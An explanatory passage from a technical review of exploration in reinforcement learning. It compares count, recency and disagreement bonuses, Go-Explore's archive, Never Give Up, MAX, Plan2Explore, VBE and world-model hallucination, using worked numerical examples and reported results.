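With an exact table of the environment and full planning, the agent in the two mazes should eventually return to the western frontier, because visits to the east lower the bonuses there while the bonus at the frontier stays the same. Suppose that the frontier is 20 steps from the start and that an untried action there has a bonus of 1. With γ = 0.99, this bonus is worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82, at the start. The agent may still prefer the east maze for a while. If it has visited each square on the western route 100 times, each has a count bonus of 0.1. Assuming that its later prospects are the same either way, the agent goes west once the bonus on each eastern square falls below about 0.14, which takes some 50 visits to each.

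The guarantees for R-MAX and similar tabular algorithms support this conclusion, because they would not hold if these agents could permanently abandon a frontier that led to much higher reward.

The protection weakens when the agent discards old experience. Dyna's table keeps an entry for every state-action pair the agent has tried, but a neural world model usually trains on a limited store of experience. If the store holds a million steps and the agent spends its next million in the east maze, the store no longer contains any transitions from the west maze. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote, without testing it, that a large enough store could in theory prevent detachment but that large stores make training less stable.

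*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence that agents neglect alternatives after their policies change. In one task, the agent's first action sends it into one of two chains, one ending in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. At each step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. PPO, which has no world model, was trained with a bonus from random network distillation. On chains of 5, 10 and 15 steps, it found the larger reward in 40%, 50% and 55% of 20 runs, about what one would expect if it explored only one chain to the end. In the illustrated run, the agent reached the end of one chain, its policy quickly became deterministic, and it stopped exploring the other chain.

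The paper's algorithm, PC-PG, keeps its earlier policies and starts new exploration from states that those policies reach. Its bonus is high only for states that none of them visits often. PC-PG found the larger reward in every run. This suggests that keeping policies that reach old frontiers helps, although the reward at the end of the first chain also gave PPO an incentive to stay there.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, removed that complication by testing agents without any task reward. Four corridors led away from the starting point, and the agents learned by Q-learning without a model. BeBold, their own bonus, rewards a step from s to s′ by

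b = max( 1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0 )

In the full form of the method, the agent receives this bonus only on its first visit to s′ in an episode. If the states along a path have visit counts of 100, 50, 10 and 1, the three bonuses are 0.01, 0.08 and 0.90, which total 0.99. Because the intermediate terms cancel, a longer corridor does not offer a larger total. An ordinary count bonus does offer a larger total in a longer corridor, so the agent may spend a long time in one corridor before it tries the others.

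| Bonus | Visits: 40-step corridor | First 10-step corridor | 30-step corridor | Second 10-step corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 66,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 |
| Random network distillation | 200 | 70,000 | 200 | 26,000 |
| BeBold with exact counts | 26,000 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 29,000 |

These are averages over four runs. The count agent's visits look roughly proportional to corridor length, but the runs differed widely, and Zhang and colleagues report that the agent concentrated on only two of the four corridors. The agent with random network distillation almost ignored both long corridors. It is unclear from the totals whether it explored part of them and then left, as detachment implies, or hardly entered them.

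The network that measures novelty can forget too. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) tracked the bonuses that random network distillation gave when the agent was about to die in the video game James Bond. These bonuses fell between 20 million and 60 million frames of training but had risen again by 100 million, as if the familiar scenes were new. Such forgetting could bring an agent back to an abandoned frontier by luck, but here it restored the bonuses for moments just before death.

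Short imagined trajectories are another possible cause. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps at a time, so a bonus 200 steps away can influence the actor at the start only through about 13 successive critic estimates. Discounting alone, with γ = 0.997, would leave 55% of the bonus after 200 steps, but if each estimate also loses a tenth of the value it should pass on, only a quarter of that remains. As long as the store contains experience from the whole route, imagined trajectories can start anywhere along it and gradually correct the estimates. Short trajectories are therefore a much bigger problem once the agent has discarded experience from part of the route. This argument is based on DreamerV3's design and has not been tested directly. Keller and colleagues vary the bonus and the way the model represents observations, but keep the same basic design.

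### What a recency bonus changes

A recency bonus grows again while a state-action pair goes untried, so an abandoned frontier eventually becomes attractive again. This takes longer in larger environments, as it does for any neglected state-action pair.

Ecoffet and colleagues object that restoring bonuses could restart the cycle. The agent would return to the west maze, use up the restored bonuses near the entrance, drift away and forget the route again. This is a serious problem for an agent that must relearn the way each time, but it applies less to Dyna-Q+ with an exact table. The action at the western frontier has gone untried for longer than the actions leading to it, so its bonus is larger. Planning can carry that bonus back to the start, which gives a returning agent a reason to go all the way to the frontier.

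That advantage depends on the model. Ady and colleagues point out that an agent often cannot form a specific intention to visit a distant place unless it can simulate experience far from its current position. If the world model no longer represents the west maze, a growing bonus there cannot influence the agent's decisions.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore stores the frontier explicitly instead of relying on bonuses to lead the agent back. It groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has reached. The original version uses a simulator that can save and restore its exact state. It begins with only the starting state in the archive and then repeats four steps:

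1. It chooses a cell from the archive at random, favouring promising ones.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, by restoring the saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it tends to keep moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored trajectory.

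Storing the route prevents detachment, and returning without random actions prevents derailment. The choice of cell still depends on novelty. The formula that *TopoExplore* (2026) gives for the original method can be simplified to

weight(c) = 1 + Σ wᵢ / (vᵢ(c) + ε)^pᵢ + neighbour term

The counters vᵢ record how often the agent has chosen the cell, how often it has seen the cell, and how often it has chosen the cell since exploration from there last found something new or better. The weights wᵢ and exponents pᵢ set each counter's influence, and ε prevents division by zero. The neighbour term raises the weight of cells with unvisited neighbours. A cell's weight never falls below 1, so the agent never rules it out.

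The agent should favour promising cells because an archive can also become too large to revisit. If the agent weighted 10,000 cells equally, it would choose any particular one about once in a million exploratory actions.

This phase produces a sequence of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly as before. A second phase, robustification, turns the sequence into a policy that copes with randomness. The agent starts near the end of a successful trajectory and practises with ordinary reinforcement learning until it matches the recorded score. The starting point then moves further back, until the agent can play from the beginning. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, robustification worked in 40% of attempts with one trajectory to learn from and in all five attempts with ten.

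### The results on two Atari games

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall were the main tests of exploration at the time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of precise actions to reach the next reward. Pitfall has only 32 positive rewards across 255 rooms, and many actions incur small penalties, so ordinary agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. In 2019, the best methods with exploration bonuses averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and none scored above zero on Pitfall when the test included randomness.

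The first version of Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific information. With that information, it averaged 666,474 there and 59,494 on Pitfall. The 2020 paper improved several of these results in tests with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
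| Best earlier result | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, cells from reduced images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-made cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, hand-made cells, no restored states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

These scores show that Go-Explore as a whole worked far better than its competitors, but they do not measure how much detachment had hurt the others, because the methods differed in several ways. Go-Explore kept an archive, returned directly to archived states, repeated its random actions and used trajectories for later training. Ecoffet and colleagues present detachment and derailment as a hypothesis about why earlier algorithms failed.

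### Resettable simulators and hand-made cells

The most common objection to Go-Explore's original results is that a real robot cannot restore an earlier state of the world. Most competing algorithms also had to deal with randomness throughout training, whereas Go-Explore faced it only during robustification. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that researchers already train many robots in simulators, and that the reliability of the final policy is what matters in such cases.

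Restoring states can still produce a solution that no policy could repeat reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a busy road. If it saves its progress after every lucky step, it may find a way straight through the traffic and discard the longer route over a bridge. Robustification could then fail, because the next stream of cars will be different.

Policy-based Go-Explore trains a network that takes a target cell as input, so it doesn't need to restore saved states. The agent follows the best stored trajectory to its destination one cell at a time. If it takes too long to reach the next cell, it acts more randomly, so it explores on the way only when it is stuck. After it arrives, it can also use the network to head for new targets. In the two Atari games, exploring this way eventually discovered more than four times as many cells as taking random actions.

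The agent was trained with sticky actions and reached the scores in the last row of the table after 12 billion frames of Montezuma's Revenge and 10 billion of Pitfall. It outperformed the earlier methods without resets but scored much lower than the version that used resets.

However, that experiment relied on hand-made cells, which recorded the agent's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and the keys it held. The algorithm therefore did not have to work out which differences between images matter. With restored states, replacing reduced images with hand-made cells raised the score about 40-fold on Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold on Pitfall. The version with reduced images needed no such information, and the 2020 paper adjusted the image size and number of grey levels automatically, but that version restored states. The published scores therefore show that Go-Explore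 could work without hand-made cells or without restored states, but not that it could work without both.

Zhang and colleagues criticise Go-Explore for its many hand-tuned stages and present BeBold as a simpler alternative that needs no archive. In a fixed set of seven connected rooms, BeBold discovered every room within 5 million steps, while random network distillation had not got past the fifth after nearly 10 million. On Montezuma's Revenge, BeBold's preliminary scores were about 10,000 and 13,000 with two networks, better than random network distillation but well below Go-Explore. BeBold is also vulnerable to noise, because random changes in an observation can make the agent appear to have crossed a frontier.

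### Restoring the bonuses every episode

*Never Give Up* addresses the loss of bonuses on the way to a frontier without storing the route. Its episodic bonus resets, so the western squares earn bonuses again even if the agent has crossed them a thousand times. The lifelong novelty factor α then scales this bonus:

b = b_episodic × min( max(α, 1), 5 )

The agent can earn up to five times as much for reaching a state that is new over its lifetime as for reaching a familiar one, but α never reduces the episodic bonus. The agent therefore always has an incentive to pass through familiar states and a larger incentive to reach new ones.

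*Never Give Up* averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall without demonstrations or hand-made features. That is higher than Go-Explore's score with reduced images, but the test did not include sticky actions, so the comparison is not fair. The method only partly solves the problem of forgetting. The restored bonuses encourage the agent to search the west maze again, but its network still has to retain or relearn the skills needed to get through it.

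*Agent57* (2020) extended this approach. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), it outscored the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Ecoffet and colleagues note that its tests were also mostly deterministic. Agent57 needed a great deal of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 on the game Alien after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. MEME, the faster agent introduced in that paper, scored about 84,000 after a billion.

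### Returning to frontiers with a world model

More recent agents combine Go-Explore's division between returning and exploring with a learned world model. *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which one policy takes the agent as close as it can to a chosen goal and another explores from wherever it ends up. Choosing a goal replaces choosing a cell from Go-Explore's archive. If the goal is too easy, the second policy starts in familiar territory and finds little new.

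*Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the need for hand-made cells. Its agent, CE², groups states by their representation in the world model and chooses goals at the edges of the groups. CE² outperformed earlier exploration methods on difficult simulated robot tasks. However, finding the groups and estimating how much there is to explore around each goal takes considerable computation.

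Another agent, MoReFree, explores without resetting the environment between attempts. It moves back and forth between starting states and goals, which gives it more data near both and makes the routes between them less likely to disappear from its stored experience. Its exploration policy earns a bonus where several learned models disagree about what will happen next. In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024), MoReFree covered more of the state space than the four methods it was compared with.

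Demonstrations can serve as a permanent record of where to go. The agent in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) draws its goals from demonstrations and practises reaching them in imagined trajectories. A second policy, trained to imitate the demonstrations, then explores from the point the agent has reached. The agent keeps these goals even if it discards its own experience, but its exploration stays close to what the demonstrator did.

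Some agents built on language models also use an archive. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares several that keep Go-Explore's archive but use a language model, instead of hand-written rules, to choose the most promising-looking state to return to. The model also chooses which actions to try there. If it judges states poorly, the agent can still neglect a frontier that its archive has preserved.

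## Reactivity: rewarding novelty only after it is found

After an agent returns to a frontier, it still has to explore beyond it, which the original version of Go-Explore does by taking random actions. Many agents with exploration bonuses also depend on chance, because they earn a bonus only for what they have already observed. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) calls this reactive exploration, in which the agent finds something new by accident and the bonus then leads it to return. In active exploration, the agent instead uses a world model to plan towards novelty it has not yet encountered.

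### How a bonus comes too late

Suppose a Q-learning agent stands before two doors and all its estimates are zero. It takes the left door and earns a count bonus of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the left door rises to 0.1, while its estimate for the right door stays at zero. The bonus shrinks with every visit but never turns negative, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will use the left door forever. The right door is now more novel, but the agent has never received the bonus for taking it.

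An agent that is rewarded for novelty only after finding it lacks what Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) call first-visit optimism in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. The problem comes from how the agent learns the bonus, not from the formula for novelty. R-MAX and MBIE-EB avoid it because their models are optimistic about every untried state-action pair.

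The effect of a reactive bonus also lasts too long. Shyam and colleagues point out that the agent has to unlearn the reward once the novelty has worn off, a problem they call over-commitment. If bonuses have raised a value estimate to 1 and then stop, each further visit with a learning rate of α = 0.1 reduces the estimate by a tenth. The estimate takes 22 visits to fall below 0.1, and the agent learns little from any of them. An agent that trains on stored experience can unlearn faster if it recalculates old bonuses using its current measure of novelty. If it keeps the original bonuses, it continues to learn from rewards for visiting places that are no longer new.

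### How far Dyna-Q+ looks ahead

Dyna-Q+ would try the right door and can even head for an untried door from far away, so its exploration is active to that extent.

Dyna-Q+ cannot plan beyond an untried door, however, because its model represents an untried action as leading back to the same state. A door to a cupboard and a door to an unexplored wing therefore look equally attractive to the agent. Dyna-Q+ also cannot generalise. Even if "up" has moved the agent up one square in a hundred places, the agent still has to test it in the next one.

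A model that generalises could remove both limits. It could predict what lies a few steps past the frontier, and the agent could skip tests whose results the model already predicts correctly. But the agent then needs a way to distinguish predictions based on evidence from guesses.

### Disagreement as a forecast of information

MAX, the algorithm of Shyam and colleagues, trains an ensemble of several models on the agent's experience. Where the data settle what will happen, the models make similar predictions. Elsewhere they tend to differ, because each started from different random weights or saw different parts of the data. MAX measures the ensemble disagreement for a state-action pair by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

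u(s,a) = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy of a probability distribution, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

Suppose two models predict whether a door will open. The first gives a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.531 bits. If both models instead give 0.5, all three entropies are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. A fair coin toss that both models have learned therefore earns no bonus, which is how disagreement avoids the noisy-TV problem in principle.

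The agent can also expect to learn 0.531 bits about which model is right. It starts with equal confidence in both. Bayes' rule raises its confidence to 0.9 in the first model if the door opens, or in the second if the door stays shut. Either way, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. The agent can calculate this reduction before it touches the door.

MAX then turns the ensemble into an imagined environment in which u is the only reward. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen model predicts the next state. The agent searches for behaviour that collects as much disagreement as possible, carries it out in the real environment, trains the models on the results and plans again. Because imagined trajectories can continue past the states the agent has visited, it can aim for disagreement several steps beyond them.

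The sum of the bonuses along an imagined path is too high if the path visits the same place twice. Data from a real first visit would reduce the bonus for the second, but the models do not change during planning. Shyam and colleagues report that MAX sometimes planned to loop between two uncertain states instead of visiting many different states. Dyna-Q+ has a similar weakness, since a simulated agent can collect the same recency bonus on every lap. Frequent replanning limits the problem, because the models' disagreement shrinks after the agent's first real lap.

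### Tests of planning ahead

Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states with two actions each, so there were 100 transitions to discover. The agent started in the second state, and each episode lasted 59 steps. In about half of the states, "left" and "right" were swapped at random, so the agent could not succeed by always choosing the same action. MAX used three models and acted randomly for the first three episodes.

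MAX discovered every transition in about 15 episodes, while two reactive methods had found 40% after 60 episodes. One was a neural version of Q-learning with a bonus for first-time transitions, taken from an exact table. The other was Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value networks and follows a different one in each episode. The gap shows how many episodes planning can save, but MAX had one advantage because it used no rewards, while the other two methods were also trained to earn the chain's rewards, including a small one close to the start.

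The researchers then made the first state a trap in which every action moved the agent out or left it there with equal probability. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. The models had learned from a limited number of random outcomes, so their estimates differed by chance. If one model estimates the probability of leaving at 0.4 and another at 0.6, they disagree by 0.029 bits, although there is nothing left to discover. That bonus is small, but it was right next to the starting point, while the unexplored states were far away.

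A second experiment better isolated the effect of planning. A simulated four-legged robot had to explore a U-shaped maze, with a little random noise in its movements. Shyam and colleagues compared MAX with a reactive counterpart that used the same kind of ensemble and measure of disagreement but trained its policy only on transitions the robot had actually experienced. MAX reached the far end of the maze in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps. By then, the reactive counterpart was only about halfway through.

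MAX's advantage over the reactive agent came from the imagined trajectories, not from avoiding over-commitment, since both agents recalculated their bonuses with the latest models and relearned their policies from scratch every 25 steps. Some of the advantage may reflect the amount of training rather than foresight, because MAX's policy trained on imagined trajectories in addition to the training that the reactive policy had. MAX also needed far more computation. None of the agents could use its learned model to plan a route to a goal in this maze, which Shyam and colleagues attribute partly to errors that build up over long imagined trajectories.

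### Plan2Explore: disagreement in a neural world model

MAX worked with compact descriptions of the state, such as the positions of the robot's joints. Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) presented in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, applies the idea to camera images. It is built on the first version of Dreamer and starts with data from a few random episodes. It then repeats four steps:

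1. It trains the world model on all the data collected so far.
2. It trains an ensemble of five small networks on the same data. Each predicts the features of the next image from the world model's compact state and the action.
3. It trains an exploration policy on trajectories that the world model imagines, with the ensemble's disagreement as the reward.
4. It runs this policy in the real environment and adds the new experience to its data.

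Plan2Explore generates trajectories with a single world model and uses its ensemble of five small networks only to score them, whereas MAX generates trajectories with the ensemble itself. Plan2Explore's approach keeps the extra computation low. The score is based on the variance of the five networks' predictions. If they predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for one feature, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.125. The agent combines these variances over 1,024 features.

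For a random outcome, all five networks should eventually predict the average, so the variance between their predictions should fade, though more slowly where there is more noise. If each network learned the average from its own resampled set of n outcomes with standard deviation σ, the variance would be roughly σ²/n. An outcome with ten times the standard deviation therefore needs 100 times as many observations before its bonus falls to the same level. The variance also ignores how noisy each outcome is. For a given difference between two predicted averages, it is much easier to tell which network is right when the outcome is nearly deterministic than when it is mostly noise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence accounts for this if the models predict the noise correctly.

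Sekar and colleagues also built a version that could not plan to visit states more than one step away from its stored experience. It used the same disagreement bonus but behaved like a reactive agent, and its world model was less useful for later tasks. This agrees with the result from the U-shaped maze, but with images as input.

### What information gain guarantees

MAX and Plan2Explore both approximate information gain, but neither came with a proof that the bonus disappears. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves this for agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics, and its data are enough to identify them, the information gain from another transition converges to zero. The agent's value estimates then converge to those of the task alone, so the bonus does not permanently bias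 them.

The paper distinguishes the actual gain, which the agent can compute only after seeing the next state, from the expected gain, which it can compute beforehand. Suppose the agent considers two models equally likely, and one gives a probability of 1 that a door will open while the other gives 0.5. If the door stays shut, the agent knows that the second model is right and has gained 1 bit. If the door opens, it has gained only 0.08 bits. The expected gain is 0.31 bits, which is also the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the two predictions. A reactive bonus rewards the actual gain, so it doesn't give a planner the expected gain it needs.

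The proof also covers how fast the bonus fades if the agent represents its beliefs with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown smooth function. After n observations the bonus is of order

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together and α here measures how smooth the dynamics are. With d = 2 and α = 1, the agent needs 16 times as much data to halve the bound. With d = 10, it needs 4,096 times as much. Smoother dynamics help considerably: with d = 10 and α = 5, the factor is 16 again. The rate assumes that the agent samples at random, and choosing what to observe may improve on it.

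Gaussian processes are too slow for large problems, so the practical algorithm can use an ensemble instead, although the proof applies to ensembles only approximately. On a chain of 50 states, the ensemble explored almost as well as the Gaussian process, which suggests that the approximation reduces exploration only slightly in small environments.

In one test, agents had 1,000 steps to get a car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth, with noise in its movements. A planning agent with expected information gain as its bonus reached the top in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was constant and in 18 when it varied with the car's speed and position. With the entropy of the prediction as its bonus, which mixes ignorance with noise, the planning agent succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. An agent that did not plan and received the information-gain bonus only in retrospect never reached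 the top under constant noise.

The last comparison changes two things at once, since the planning agent also practised on imagined trajectories. A further experiment in four simple mazes tested the two separately. Planning without a bonus hardly improved on a standard algorithm. The agent with both planning and the bonus reached the goal in far fewer steps than agents that only planned or only received the bonus in retrospect. Its advantage was smallest in an open maze with no obstacles.

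### First-visit optimism without a world model

An agent can also be optimistic about untried actions without predicting what they do. Wahab and colleagues call their method Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors, or VBE. It leaves the reward alone and adds a bonus when the agent chooses an action, as in the simpler variant of Dyna-Q+. The agent takes the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + c b(s,a)

where c sets the weight of the bonus. To obtain b, VBE creates several networks f₁, f₂ and so on with fixed random weights. It treats each as if it were the value function of some unknown task, and a second network f̂ᵢ learns to match it. The bonus is the largest remaining error:

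b(s,a) = max |f̂ᵢ(s,a) − fᵢ(s,a)|

The two networks in each pair start with different random weights, so their outputs generally differ for an action the agent has never tried. In the two-door example, the right door would have a bonus from the start. Wahab and colleagues prove that, with a large enough ensemble or a large enough c, there is a high probability that any given action initially looks better than a chosen threshold.

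This resembles random network distillation, but the learning networks do not train on the target values directly. VBE instead constructs a reward that is consistent with each random function:

rᵢ = fᵢ(s,a) − γ fᵢ(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent currently considers best in s′. If fᵢ is 0.8 for the present pair and 0.5 for the next, and γ is 0.95, the reward is 0.325. In the discounted sum of these rewards, every term cancels except the first, so the correct value is 0.8. The learning network reaches this value by the same kind of update as Q-learning, in which each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state. An error in a later state therefore keeps the bonus high in the states leading to it, which gives the agent a reason to cross familiar states.

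Wahab and colleagues tested this in Deepsea, a grid in which only one sequence of actions leads to the far corner. They removed all rewards and counted the states each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. On a grid 50 squares wide, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable states. Random network distillation largely stopped finding new ones after about 300. A version of VBE that trained directly on the random functions fell in between because its bonuses faded too early. That version also had first-visit optimism, so the experiment shows that optimism about the next action is not enough without a way to carry uncertainty back from later states.

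The results on six Atari games, with three runs per game, were less clear. VBE did better than Bootstrapped DQN in all six but only about as well as random network distillation, which was slightly ahead in Pitfall. Wahab and colleagues have no proof that the bonus always disappears while the agent's behaviour keeps changing, although it did in their experiments.

VBE has no world model, so it cannot predict where an untried action leads. Like Dyna-Q+, it can guide the agent back to an untried action but cannot choose between two such actions based on where they lead. But without a model, it also avoids learning from false predicted transitions.

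### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is a good measure of uncertainty only if the networks make different errors where they lack data. Suppose an agent has walked along most of a corridor, and every step to the right has increased its position by one. All the networks may learn this rule and apply it to the squares ahead. If there is a wall ahead, they all make the same wrong prediction, so the agent earns no bonus for finding out.

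A change in the environment can cause the same problem. In Sutton's shortcut maze, the agent might have tested the barrier many times before a gap opened in it. Every model in an ensemble would have learned that there is a wall, so their disagreement would be close to zero. An agent with a disagreement bonus alone would have no more reason to look for the shortcut than Dyna-Q without a bonus. The proof that information gain fades also assumes that the environment doesn't change.

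*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) measured how disagreement responds to change in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted the next image features, and a separate readout converted the predictions into positions to measure the error in physical terms. The researchers changed the environment partway through each run and compared it with an otherwise identical run without the change.

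| Change | Physical prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as high | 0.77 times as high |
| Friction between robot and block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | 11.2 times | unchanged |

The models could not have predicted the shove, but two steps later, when their inputs included the displaced block, their disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the networks' inputs. The networks received the robot's speed directly and hardly used the images to infer how the block had responded, so they could not detect a change in its response. A more varied ensemble would not help if none of its members used the images for this purpose.

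The networks did not continue training during these tests. An exploring agent would add the surprising transitions to its data, and its models might then disagree for a while. But the agent would first have to find the change without help from its bonus.

Other measurements differ on how reliable disagreement is inside an imagined trajectory, where an actively exploring agent uses it. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, disagreement's correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell almost to chance level over imagined trajectories of up to 50 steps. They also cite Berger and colleagues, who found that imagined trajectories in recurrent world models, the type that Plan2Explore uses, tend to drift back towards familiar states. The predictions agree again there, even though the trajectory has left its true course. An agent would then underestimate how much there is to learn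 far away.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured errors in image features instead of physical positions. Disagreement among five networks correlated with the error at 0.678 when the actions resembled those in the training data. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, too close to zero to show a relationship. This is a serious weakness for exploration, because an exploring agent tries actions unlike those it has already recorded.

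*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found better results in a world model for robots. Among trajectories compared at the same number of imagined steps, those with more disagreement also had larger errors, and the weakest of five such correlations was 0.582. That finding comes from one published model, and the researchers' own models provided too few independent cases for an equally strong check. Whether disagreement predicts error far from the data therefore seems to depend on the model, and an agent's designer should test this before relying on it.

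### Planning towards states that do not exist

World models can also produce false novelty. *MEND* (2026) defines a predicted state as hallucinated if the agent could not have reached it by the action it took, such as a position on the other side of a wall. Later predictions build on earlier ones, so one hallucination can make the rest of a trajectory wrong. If each imagined step has a 2% chance of a hallucination, 28% of 16-step trajectories and 87% of 100-step trajectories contain at least one.

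An optimistic agent can get stuck pursuing a state it can't reach, because it never visits the state and so the state never becomes familiar. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues studied this problem in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2024). They used BorderWorld, a 42 by 42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. The agents' model was correct except that it allowed steps into the border. All value estimates started at 1, equal to the reward at the goal.

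With γ = 0.95, a step into the border then appears to be worth 0.95. A square 20 steps from the goal has a true value of 0.38, so walking into the border looks much better than walking to the goal. The step fails when the agent tries it, but in this experiment the model did not learn from the failure, and planning restored the false value.

The researchers ran each of five planning methods 30 times, for 250,000 steps per run. Two simulated forwards from real states and updated those states towards the values of imagined ones, as Dyna-Q does. Both stopped improving early, with high values all along the edge. The other three worked backwards, generating states that could have led to a real one. One of these also failed, because it continued backwards from imagined states and could step out into the border and back in, carrying the false value with it. The two successful methods never updated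 a real state towards the value of an imagined one: one went back a single step, and the other went back several but always took its values from the real state at the end of the trajectory.

The agents had no exploration bonus, but their high initial values had the same effect of making unvisited states attractive. Dyna-Q+ avoids this error because its placeholder for untried actions never introduces a new state.

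BorderWorld was designed to produce the failure, so Aminmansour and colleagues also tried three standard tasks with models learned from 100,000 transitions. In two of them, catching falling objects and crossing a field of puddles, the three methods that had failed in BorderWorld did worse than Q-learning without planning. In the third, balancing a pole, two of these methods did better than Q-learning. Letting the models continue to learn changed some results but did not remove the problem. An agent that goes to a state because its hallucinated value is too high at least collects data that can correct the model, but if the value is too low, the agent avoids the state and the error can persist.

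Hallucinations also occur in much larger models. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter network, similar to Dreamer 4, on 200 tasks. Given a new maze, the model sometimes placed the agent and the goal correctly but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. In its simulation of Pong, the ball sometimes jumped back into play after a point. These errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data.

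Hansen and Wang used three signals to predict these errors, including how much the model's forecasts vary when it generates the same step several times. All three rose with the amount of movement in the scene, whether or not the model was wrong, so they divided each signal by the typical change from one step to the next. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that disagreement mainly followed how much the block was moving. Without such a correction, an agent rewarded for uncertainty may simply look for fast movement.

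Hansen and Wang then used the corrected signals as exploration bonuses. The agent imagined several trajectories of 32 steps, chose the one in which the model seemed most likely to hallucinate, and followed it in the real environment for 16 steps before planning again. Data from as few as 50 such trajectories were enough to adapt the model to environments outside its training data. The method works because the agent carries out the imagined actions in the real environment and records what happens, even if the predicted state does not exist. It is less suited to random environments, where predictions of the same step should vary however much data the model is trained on.

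## Mixing the bonus with the task reward

An agent that seeks out real, learnable novelty can still learn a poor policy for its task. Many agents with exploration bonuses learn a single set of values from the task reward plus a weighted bonus, so each estimate mixes an action's expected task reward with its expected bonus. This makes the values harder to learn, and the designer has to choose the weight.

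### One state and two actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 0.5, and action B, which gives 0.4. The best policy is always to take A. The agent has already learned A's reward, but an exploration bonus now leads it to choose B.

With a count bonus of weight 1, B yields a total of 1.4 on the first try, 0.9 on the fourth and 0.5 on the hundredth. Q-learning assumes that a state-action pair has a fixed average reward, but here the reward depends on how often the agent has tried the pair, which the state does not record. *Never Give Up* makes the same point formally, stating that the agent faces a partially observed problem if the bonus varies in ways that cannot be predicted from the state and action.

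Value estimates also lag behind a fading bonus, which is the over-commitment that Shyam and colleagues describe. If B's bonus is 1 for ten tries and then stops, a step size of 0.1 raises Q(B) from zero to 0.91, and the agent needs 16 more tries before Q(B) falls below A's 0.5.

A bonus that never fades can make the agent permanently prefer the worse action. If noise in B's outcome earns a prediction-error bonus of 0.2 every time, Q(B) settles at 0.6. The agent then prefers B forever, even though it has estimated the sum of reward and bonus perfectly. This happens whenever B's permanent bonus advantage is above 0.1.

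A recency bonus never fades for good either, but it makes the agent alternate. If the estimates always match the current totals, the agent takes B whenever 0.4 + κ√τ for B exceeds 0.5 + κ√τ for A:

| κ | The agent tries B | Task reward lost per 1,000 steps | Average delay in noticing a change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every 2nd step | 50 | 1 step |
| 0.1 | every 5th step | 20 | 2 or 3 steps |
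| 0.01 | every 122nd step | 0.8 | 61 steps |
| 0.001 | every 10,202nd step | 0.01 | 5,100 steps |

At the top of the table the agent largely ignores the task, and at the bottom it hardly explores.

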